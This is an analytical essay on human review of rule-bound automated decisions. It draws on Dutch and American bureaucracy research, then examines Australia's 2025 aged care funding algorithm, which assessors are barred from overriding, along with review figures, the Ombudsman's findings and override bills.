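# Human discretion and control in rule-bound automated decisions

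## Rules, discretion and what it means for a reviewer to control a decision

Governments and companies make many decisions about benefits, fines, care and insurance with rule-bound systems, which apply fixed criteria to recorded facts, usually in software. A person, the reviewer, often checks the result before it takes effect, but not every reviewer can change it. In the Netherlands before 1990, a public prosecutor could reduce a driver's fine if convinced that a traffic sign had been missing. Then the country moved traffic offences out of criminal law and into an automated system of cameras and fixed penalties. Drivers could still appeal, and a prosecutor would still look at the file. But according to the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine for a missing sign,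 because the law did not allow it and the agencies involved had no way of doing it.

### Why officials have discretion

The prosecutor lost discretion, which is the freedom an official has, within the law, to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Lipsky (1980). He argues that the daily choices of street-level bureaucrats, the police officers, teachers, welfare workers and judges who deal with the public directly, add up to the policy people live under, whatever the legislature wrote. A police officer decides whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Prison guards write up inmates for "silent insolence", so each guard has to judge what counts as a dirty look.

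Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Much frontline work is too complicated to script. No set of instructions could tell a police officer, for example, how to intervene in every hostile encounter. Some of the work requires attention to individual circumstances, as when a court sentences an offender, and people want that attention even though uniform sentences might be more equal. Discretion also supports legitimacy, because officials think better of their work when they have something to decide, and clients accept an agency more readily when they believe the person across the desk can help them. This last reason calls for some caution, because clients may still believe an official can help them after the official has lost the power to do so.

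Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. The welfare regulations Lipsky describes were so extensive and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively, and choosing which rules to enforce is a use of discretion. Software removes this source of discretion because a program can easily apply thousands of rules.

### The case for fixed rules

Legislators have good reasons to limit discretion, and the history of the Dutch student grant illustrates most of them. Bovens and Zouridis recount that for decades, officials at the grants department decided who was gifted enough, who was poor enough and how much each student should get. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw an applicant arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Two students in the same position could receive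 different grants, and neither had much basis for an appeal, because the ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right.

A fixed rule deals with a good deal of this. People with the same recorded circumstances get the same result, and they can work out beforehand what it will be. A representative body has adopted the criteria in public, which nobody could claim for the view about sewing. An official who dislikes an applicant has no way to act on it. (The criteria may themselves be prejudiced, of course, but then the prejudice is on paper, where a court or a newspaper can find it.)

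*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. No tax authority has the staff to examine every return by hand. Automated decisions are also not necessarily worse than manual ones. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (programs that encode the legal rules) fully supported them.

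Even a little room for exceptions can undo a rule. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects, adopted a procedure meant to remove staff discretion. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused those offers would go to the bottom of the list. The procedure failed. Lipsky describes how employees who wanted to keep the better projects for their traditional clients, elderly poor whites, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely. Files went missing, then reappeared for favoured applicants. Project managers left vacancies unreported or showed unwelcome applicants only the unsafe flats.

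Lipsky also describes a contrasting case. American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission. Doctors who thought this rule foolish listed patients as expected admissions and treated them anyway. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. The doctors and the housing staff stretched an exception past its purpose in much the same way, and it is hard to see how a drafter could write a rule that allows what the doctors did but prevents what the housing staff did.

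Both rules and discretion have drawbacks, and Lipsky observes that reformers tend to push first toward one and then toward the other. Under strict rules, a driver who passed a spot where the sign had fallen down pays the same fine as a driver who ignored the sign. Bovens and Zouridis call this arbitrariness too, though it comes from a procedure too rigid to take account of a relevant fact, rather than from biased officials as the older kind did.

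### Where the discretion goes

Government still has discretion after officials at the counter lose it. Bovens and Zouridis trace that discretion through three stages, and the student grant went through all of them.

In a *street-level bureaucracy*, an official handles the whole case. The grant officers knew many of their students, phoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated parents' income when the parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. The main check was that a superior signed the decision.

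In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials handle cases through a computer. In the mid-1960s the machines only stored information and printed letters. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the step before it. A template for decisions requires fixed categories of decision, and those categories determine which facts the agency needs to collect. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the grant officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

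A *system-level bureaucracy* also eliminates the clerks' jobs. Applicants enter their own data, the software draws the rest from other agencies, and employees handle individual cases only when somebody complains. The remaining staff build and maintain the system, manage its production, or answer questions from the public.

At this last stage, the people with discretion are the system designers, the lawyers who work with them and the IT specialists. They have to decide what a vague word in the statute will mean in code. When designers translated the student travel allowance into the grant software, they chose one reading of the rules, which the administrative court later rejected. A grant officer who misreads a provision harms the applicants whose cases he handles, but the same misreading in software affects every applicant the provision covers, and there may be no officer handling the cases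 who could notice it.

Zouridis and his co-authors looked at the same agencies again eighteen years later and thought the engineers' freedom had grown. Small teams now propose a steady stream of minor applications and links between systems, and data analysts, a newer profession, work out which kinds of case make up a risk category. Legislatures sometimes adjust the law to fit the software. They also describe chains of agencies, in which the tax authority's computer fixes a person's income figure and other agencies use it to decide on means-tested support. A reviewer in one of those agencies presumably receives the figure as a given.

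Where the law is complicated, frontline staff can still influence a result through the data they enter, and Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch research that found automation had hidden frontline discretion rather than removed it. The three stages describe large "decision factories", and Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. A statute that lists interests for an official to weigh is harder to convert into code than one of the form "if income is below this, pay that".

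### A test for control

A reviewer controls a decision if they can change the outcome by judging differently, on adequate grounds. Their job title does not show whether they have this power. If the outcome would have been the same had they judged otherwise, they are a nominal reviewer, however carefully they read the file. The Dutch prosecutor is a nominal reviewer on the question of whether the sign was missing, because the fine stays the same even if the prosecutor concludes that it was.

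A reviewer who accepts every output may still have control, since the system may be very good. A low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers replace) therefore doesn't show on its own that reviewers lack control. Control also requires that the reviewer can change a result "on adequate grounds". Someone with ten seconds and no file can change a result by clicking a button, but has no adequate grounds for doing so. A reviewer may also have control over only part of a decision, such as whether a recorded fact is right but not what follows from it.

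Many systems offer options that only appear to give a person a choice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call these pseudo-options. Their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's input by default. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line. An official who can refuse to approve a wrong payment only by leaving the claimant with nothing has a real but unattractive option.

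*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they have fewer choices. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a support system left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every available action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people with a single available action felt less responsible than the others, while the groups with two, four and six did not differ from one another. The single-action group also made the best decisions, because their one available action was the right one in every round but the last.

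The number of buttons had little effect on how responsible people felt once there were at least two. In the last round, nobody could have prevented the crash, so by the counterfactual test nobody controlled that outcome, yet the people with a menu still felt responsible. Their answers may partly reflect the earlier rounds, where a right choice existed, and the participants were volunteers with no drone at stake. Even so, a reviewer's sense of being in charge seems to be weak evidence that they are.

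### What control depends on

To pass the test, a reviewer needs authority, information, time and freedom from penalty for disagreeing with the system. Authority means that the law permits a different result and the software can carry it out. The reviewer also needs the facts of the case, some idea of how the system arrived at its output, and enough time to use this information. Reviewers who could lose a bonus or a job for disagreeing will mostly not use their authority.

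In a similar list, Sterz and colleagues consider oversight effective if the person has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, instead lists a dozen assumptions that organisations wrongly make when they put a person in charge of a system.

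| Condition for control | Sterz and colleagues | Related mistaken assumptions in the EDPS list |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Operators have the authority to decide; they have suitable means to override |
| Information | Epistemic access | Operators know what to do; explanations of the system improve oversight |
| Time | No separate condition; time pressure weakens epistemic access and sometimes causal power | Operators are able to do the task |
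| Freedom from penalty | No separate condition; a duty to justify overrides can distort intentions | Operators have the authority to decide, even if they fear the consequences |
| Outside the definition of control | Self-control; fitting intentions | Operators have fitting intentions |

The three accounts agree closely on authority. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to standardise school grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

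Penalty needs a separate heading because a list that stops at causal power would count a reviewer as in control even if they had a working override button and good reason never to use it. Sterz and colleagues argue that accountability can improve or weaken review. People who expect to explain themselves tend to pay more attention, but if they must file a report whenever they override, and expect to have no good explanation to put in it, they may let a bad output stand, since accepting it requires no report. The EDPS adds that operators hold back from overriding for fear that the system will later turn out to have been right.

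The bottom row of the table shows a difference in purpose. Sterz and colleagues want oversight to reduce risk, so they consider what the person overseeing the system intends. Their example of failure is a racist supervisor who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That supervisor has full control, as the Boston housing staff did. Control is a narrower idea than effective oversight, and giving it to reviewers makes good corrections possible but doesn't guarantee them. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

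### Discretion that exists but goes unused

Sometimes the law gives an official a choice that the official, or the agency, does not exercise. Administrative lawyers call it fettering when an agency applies a fixed policy where the law requires an official to consider the individual case. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a Hong Kong legal guide for the public, explains that a blanket policy settles the outcome whatever the facts, so the decision-maker's mind is closed before the case arrives. A court can quash such a decision. The English Court of Appeal recently restated the principle in a case about an application by a Ms Hippolyte. Capsticks' *Discretion restated*, a law firm note, treats the ruling as a warning against a "computer says no" approach, and one that will matter more as agencies automate. The court accepted that the agency could have policy criteria and might well refuse her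 application, but required it to exercise its discretion in reaching that decision.

Dutch law has a close parallel. Bovens and Zouridis note that an agency's own policy rules do not bind officials as legislation does, and that officials must consider in every case whether to apply them, though in practice internal rules limit them a good deal.

The doctrine against fettering discretion applies only where the law gives the decision-maker some discretion. If a statute tells an agency to consider each case and the agency hard-codes its own policy into software, a claimant can argue that it has fettered its discretion. But if the statute itself dictates the result, an official who applies it without exception is obeying the law, and the claimant has to challenge the rule or persuade someone to change it. A reviewer's inability to alter the output therefore doesn't by itself show that the agency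 is acting unlawfully.

The individual's version is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things. People then become careless after a long run without consequences. This explains the bias better than laziness does. Expertise offers limited protection. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped significantly among both experienced and inexperienced readers.

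Automation bias is hard to classify under the counterfactual test. If the radiologist had judged differently, the report would have been different, so in that sense she had control and did not use it. But seeing the machine's answer first also draws attention to the evidence that fits it, which weakens the information condition. The EDPS holds that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts it mainly because a machine produced it. That seems right as a description of the outcome, but it can mislead about the remedy, because a new legal power to change the decision will not help a reviewer who already has that power and trusts the machine's answer.

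Partial automation may be especially prone to this. In the research that found better legal quality with full expert-system support, most errors came from cases where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis wondered whether the screen-level bureaucracy, in which a person and a program share each case, was the worst of their three stages.

### Who takes the blame

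A reviewer without control over a decision can still be the person whose name is on it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a collision to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technical system and, one might add, the people who designed and bought it.

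Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps that had started automatically, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish argues that the operators, though not necessarily faultless, received a share of the public blame out of proportion to their share of control.

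Another of her examples, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, is harder to judge. The driver could have braked, and investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. They also found that Uber had done too little to ensure that she kept watch. People are bad at long, uneventful monitoring, and a company that relies on it for safety bears some responsibility for the result. How much is open to argument, as it is when a caseworker who approves hundreds of correct outputs a week misses a bad one.

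Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions (in European data protection law, those without meaningful human involvement), 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but Green reads the experimental evidence as showing that people mostly cannot. They defer to bad outputs and override good ones, and neither training nor explanations reliably correct this. If he is right, requiring oversight does not reduce the harm and removes the pressure to address it. Agencies adopt systems that would otherwise look unacceptable because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and that person can be held responsible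 for any that get through.

Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise, but answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion that staff would review. After Detroit officers arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

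Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it applied the counterfactual test to the score, upholding the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that if the score made no difference, there was no reason to use it, and if scores do change sentences, the court's worries about accuracy and due process apply again.

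The argument is stronger against using oversight as an excuse than against oversight itself. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where a statistical tool may well predict better than a person and overrides tend to make things worse. The prosecutor with the missing sign, by contrast, knew a relevant fact that the system had no place for. Green's answer is that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, so they cannot be relied on to add back what it leaves out, and that an agency should build the missing factor into the system. He is surely right about factors that anyone could have foreseen, but rules will always meet some facts that nobody foresaw, and those facts can affect the decision only if a person has the power to act on them. Green himself calls it an open empirical question how far better design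 could improve human oversight, and he proposes making agencies justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence, before they use it.

His complaint about false reassurance applies most fully to the nominal reviewer, whose judgement cannot change the result. Studies of people who override badly involve reviewers who had the power to override. With a nominal reviewer, the agency gets the reassurance of a human check without giving anything up, and the person affected may spend months trying to persuade someone who cannot help.

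## Australian home care since 2025: assessors barred from changing the result

On 1 November 2025, Australia made its aged care assessors nominal reviewers of how much funding a person receives. A new Aged Care Act took effect that day, along with Support at Home, a government programme that pays for care and household help so that older people can keep living at home. A trained assessor still interviews each applicant, but an algorithm sets the level of funding, and neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision may choose a different one.

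The programme has eight ongoing levels. When it began, they ranged from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide on a care provider's website. Levels 3 and 4 differed by A$7,731 a year, or about A$149 a week.

### From interview to funding level

Assessors work through a long questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete home support assessments and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones. Assessors type the answers into an online portal or an app, or fill in a paper copy and enter it later. Officials told a Senate hearing that a complex case can take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, and assessors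 did about 24% of assessments by telephone.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails, drafts and talking points released under freedom of information law, gives the best account of how the answers are processed. The questionnaire contains 11 clinically validated instruments, standard tests of, for example, mobility, memory, incontinence and depression. The assessor uses those the person's situation requires. The algorithm then works through three layers.

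The first layer identifies functional ability, meaning what the person can do for herself. The second considers how much of the help she needs is already provided. Two women might both be unable to shower alone, for example, but one lives with a daughter who helps her every morning. The third layer adds compounding factors, which make a client's care more complicated than that of others with the same abilities and help. In an email, an official described this layer as a set of regression equations. Such an equation normally multiplies each recorded factor by a fixed weight, estimated from earlier cases, and adds up the results. The algorithm's output is one of the eight levels, a place in the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long she waits.

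Assessors can also write comments in free-text fields, and they told the department during trials that they valued this. The comments help the assessor write a support plan with the client after the algorithm has run, but the algorithm does not use them. An assessor could note that a client has stopped cooking since her husband died, but this will not affect her funding unless one of the fixed questions captures it. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked how important the fields could be if they had no bearing on the level of care. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that besides a level, the client also gets a plan and advice about what the system offers. Clients do receive both, but the plan still has to fit the budget.

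### Why the delegate has to accept the level

Under section 78 of the Act, a person called the assessment delegate decides someone's level, but the decision must follow criteria and procedures in the Aged Care Rules 2025. In the talking points, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that section 81-10 of those Rules does not allow any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. If the algorithm's output is level 5, the assessor has to accept it.

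Assessors may still override the output to recommend a short-term pathway (restorative care, end-of-life care, or transition care after a hospital stay) or a move into residential care. These replace ongoing home support with another kind of service. The department says in its question-and-answer sheet that assessors cannot override the outcome for First Nations people, but it advises them to consider culturally appropriate tests during the assessment.

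The software still has an override function, which requires a reason for each use, and the guidance gives a change from level 3 to level 4 as an example of what assessors should not do with it. The department said that it would monitor overrides regularly from the first day and raise improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, those five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion in total, so the organisations have a commercial reason to prevent improper overrides. Australian assessors seem to have the technical means to change a funding level but not the legal power, whereas the Dutch prosecutor had neither the means nor the power to reduce a fine.

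Atkinson told the senators that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance within the assessment" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person. On this account, assessors and delegates control the recorded facts but not the result the algorithm produces from them. Officials could not tell the hearing how many times delegates had challenged an output.

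Because the legislation appears to dictate the result, a claimant would struggle to argue that a delegate who accepts the algorithm's level has fettered a discretion. But an official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers and not the regression equations in the third. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) had a section on the meaning of "home support compounding factors", so a reader could learn what the term covers but could not calculate her own level from the law. A court may have to decide whether rules can bind a decision-maker to a formula they do not contain. The department says its position follows clear legal guidance, and withheld much of the correspondence about it.

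Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, but assessors appear to have learned of it much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised them an override function. The released documents include a script for phone calls telling assessment organisations, on the eve of the new Act, that the manual now limited use of the override. The accompanying sheet lists an expected question: "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", so how does the department know that the algorithm will give the correct outcome? The suggested answer is that the algorithm uses data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors exercise clinical judgement when they complete the tool, and that the department will review and update the algorithm. This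 does not cover what an assessor should do when a client's level is plainly wrong. The answer to a related question, about what happens when an assessor or delegate disagrees, is that the client can ask for a reconsideration within 28 days.

### The evidence behind the algorithm

The 22,002 assessments come from a three-month trial with real clients that began in April 2023. The department ran the trial mainly to collect a large sample of answers for refining a classification system. In 2022, it had run a small "living lab" in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and had an override available.

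The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing included parts of the review in the documents it released. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used some of the instruments. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Skipping a scale for that reason is sound clinical practice, but it leaves at most 660 people per instrument from which to estimate how those conditions affect the need for care. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

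The review's scope matters more than these gaps. Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It did not examine the model that the department was building from the data. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and said the possible presence of a human decision-maker was an important consideration in its opinion. It wrote that whether the system would perform well enough without that person was out of scope. It understood that substantial testing would come first and that the results would inform how far a person kept final responsibility. The review therefore does not support the decision to bar overrides. Nor does the figure of "over 22,000 assessments" that the department cited in its answer to staff, because that is the number of assessments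 that went into the algorithm.

The department has since said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm, but Liao reports evidence given to the Senate that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both may be right if the department tested the questionnaire on real people and the algorithm on past records, but never ran the final version on live cases while someone watched for bad results.

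It is also unclear what a correct result would be. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support people would need from their assessment answers, and that experts can disagree about this even with good instruments. It argues that no study has tested how well integrated assessments of this kind predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. If so, the algorithm reproduces a typical expert's estimate, which may well be more consistent than one assessor's opinion. But the experts worked only from answers on a form, without visiting the person's home as the assessor does. The article also argues that the error rates of 11 instruments compound when an algorithm combines them. This is less convincing as a general claim, because independent errors can partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction would not, and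 the article warns that the algorithm's funding may be systematically lower than experts would set.

### What happened to applicants

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Someone who can walk with a stick on the day of the assessment may need a hoist within months. The department says the first two layers of the algorithm concern a person's current abilities and the help they already have, which would explain the poor results for people whose condition was about to get much worse. Liao writes that the tool repeatedly failed to detect the urgency of such cases. In MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026), the charity's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, welcomed an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, but thought it would miss the central issue if it looked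 only at complaints and not at the algorithm itself. On 3 June the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease.

That took seven months. As Green would no doubt point out, designers could have foreseen motor neurone disease, and the rules are the right place to deal with a known disease. But in the meantime, an assessor who recognised the disease and knew how it would progress had no authority to act on that knowledge. The new pathway also covers only one diagnosis, so assessors are as powerless as before with any other fast-moving condition that isn't listed.

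Other accounts come from families and are harder to assess. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes a person with a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength. This person was on level 3 of 4 under the old programme and was reassessed at level 3 of 8 for Support at Home. The person's partner, who started the petition, calls the new support a fraction of the old. The couple say they cannot cover the difference from a pension, so they will give up the physiotherapy that keeps the patient walking. The petition does not show whether another assessor would have set a higher level.

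HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait for his care to start. The complaint is more about his place in the queue than his level of care. The wait also depends on how many places the government funds, and people were dying in the queue before overrides were banned. The petition cites an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. An assessor with power over priority could have moved the man up the queue, but without more places, somebody else would have moved down.

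### What the reviews show

A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department to review it. Liao reports that between November 2025 and early June 2026 the department received 989 requests and finalised 606 of them. In the whole of 2024–25, under the old system, there were 170 requests.

| Outcome of finalised reviews, early June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
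| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in these categories | 65 |
| Total | 606 |

Only the first two rows are decisions on the merits. The department changed 132 of those 224 decisions, or 59%. The changed decisions make up 22% of all 606 finalised requests, but that figure counts people who withdrew as if the department had found against them. Someone may withdraw because of exhaustion, a move into residential care or a correction that made the review unnecessary. At the Senate hearing, when the department had received about 800 requests, officials reported that 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, had led to a different decision. They did not give the breakdown needed to calculate the share of merits decisions that changed.

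A change rate of 59% is high, but it is a poor guide to the error rate across the programme, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told senators that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since 1 November and that only 0.5% of people had asked for a review. This is weak evidence that the other 99.5% of results were right, because many applicants are ill or have dementia, they have only 28 days to object, and they may not know what level they should have received. Requests have also become much more frequent. If assessors completed at least 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, fewer than one in a thousand led to a request for review that year, compared with nearly five in a thousand under the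 new system. Publicity may account for part of the rise.

Because the Rules dictate the level, many reviewers who change a result probably do so by correcting the answers or ordering a new assessment, after which the algorithm produces a different level. If the department has kept to the legal position it describes, it has little other way to change a level. In October 2025 an official warned that a set of draft instructions "still run into the authority issue", though redactions hide most of the discussion. A review of this kind helps a person whose assessor recorded something wrongly, but not someone whose answers are right and whose level is wrong. If reviews do work this way, the 92 affirmed decisions could include valid complaints that no reviewer had the power to uphold.

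### The case for a binding algorithm

The government's main argument is that the old system treated people unequally. Pugh told the hearing that similar people received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in the health of local populations can hardly explain a gap that wide, and people assessed in stricter areas had as much reason to be angry as anyone has now. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. That inference is weaker, because people may leave money unspent when they cannot find a care worker or are saving it for when their health worsens.

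Funding is also limited, and the department argues that a standard method shares it fairly. Overrides could undo this. Clients and families press for more funding and rarely for less, so most overrides would presumably raise the level, and the assessors most willing to use them would recreate the old regional differences. Boston's housing staff showed how quickly an exception can replace a rule. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, also says the new system is faster. In The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he puts the median wait for an assessment at under a month, down from as long as ten months, which compares a median with a maximum. The Australian National Audit Office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, so waits probably did fall, though by less than he suggests. The ban on overrides probably contributed little to this,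 because changing a level at the end of a three-hour assessment adds only a few minutes.

In a letter to ministers on 1 April 2026, the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned that the tool and algorithm do not adequately capture frailty, which it called the leading predictor of hospital admission and death among older Australians. It added that they under-recognise sensory impairment, miss early nutritional risks and do not properly screen for elder abuse. If the society is right, the algorithm will underfund frail people at the same rate across the country. This would meet the government's test of consistency but not the department's aim of funding people according to their clinical needs.

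Pugh also acknowledged complaints from assessors, but said the most common were "less about the outcome and more about the ability to override". These complaints are hard to separate, because an assessor who agreed with the outcomes would have little use for an override. The strongest objection to the government's position may be that it treats unlimited discretion and no discretion as the only options. The government could let assessors depart from the output if they record a reason, publish how often each organisation does so, and investigate organisations with unusual rates. The software already asks for a reason, and the department already monitors use of the override function.

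### Whether assessors are to blame for wrong results

When newspapers reported the complaints in early 2026, the department answered that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors document first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that any mistake is the assessor's fault. The department had not said so as directly, but Pugh later made a similar point to the Senate: "The IAT is only as strong as the information entered into it." The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that an assessor's input might be right and the output still entirely wrong.

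These claims concern different errors. An assessor may record that a man can dress himself because he insists that he can, and the algorithm then assigns him too low a level. The assessor had control over that mistake, and the department is right to want better assessments, although it contributes to the problem by having nearly a quarter of them done by telephone. But if the assessor records everything accurately and the weights in the third layer are too low for someone like him, she can see that the level is wrong but cannot change it. Blaming her for that result would put her in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The review figures do not show how common either error is, because the department reports only whether a decision changed, not why.

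Assessors can also use their control over the inputs dishonestly. One who has seen enough cases may work out roughly which answers lead to a higher level, and shade them for a client she believes the algorithm has failed, much as Lipsky's doctors listed outpatients as expected admissions. There is no evidence of how often this happens, but a ban on open overrides makes it more tempting. Shading is worse for everyone else than an override would be, because it puts false answers into the data the department means to use to refine the algorithm, whereas an override leaves a reason the department can check.

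### The Ombudsman's findings

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that current law does not allow assessors to replace a decision even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Weekly Times reports that the Ombudsman also found the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

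The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries lead to a result, and said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme of automated welfare debts. One was to provide a route to review, explanations in plain language and public access to business rules and algorithms, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. In one of the released emails from October 2025, an official had written that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". This is correct about the mathematics, since anyone who has a regression equation can see how it works, but outsiders did not have the equations. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks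 before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet tell whether independent specialists would be able to work out a person's result from it.

The Ombudsman criticised the department on administrative and legal grounds, for giving binding force to a system without adequate safeguards and for being unable to show that the trials applied to the system in use. Both the tool and the law, the Ombudsman noted, had changed since the 2023 trial and the consultations. But the Ombudsman did not assess the clinical accuracy of the results or work out how many people had got a wrong one, so the report does not prove that the algorithm underfunds people.

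### Proposals to restore an override

The opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a bill in 2026 that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give a right to reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

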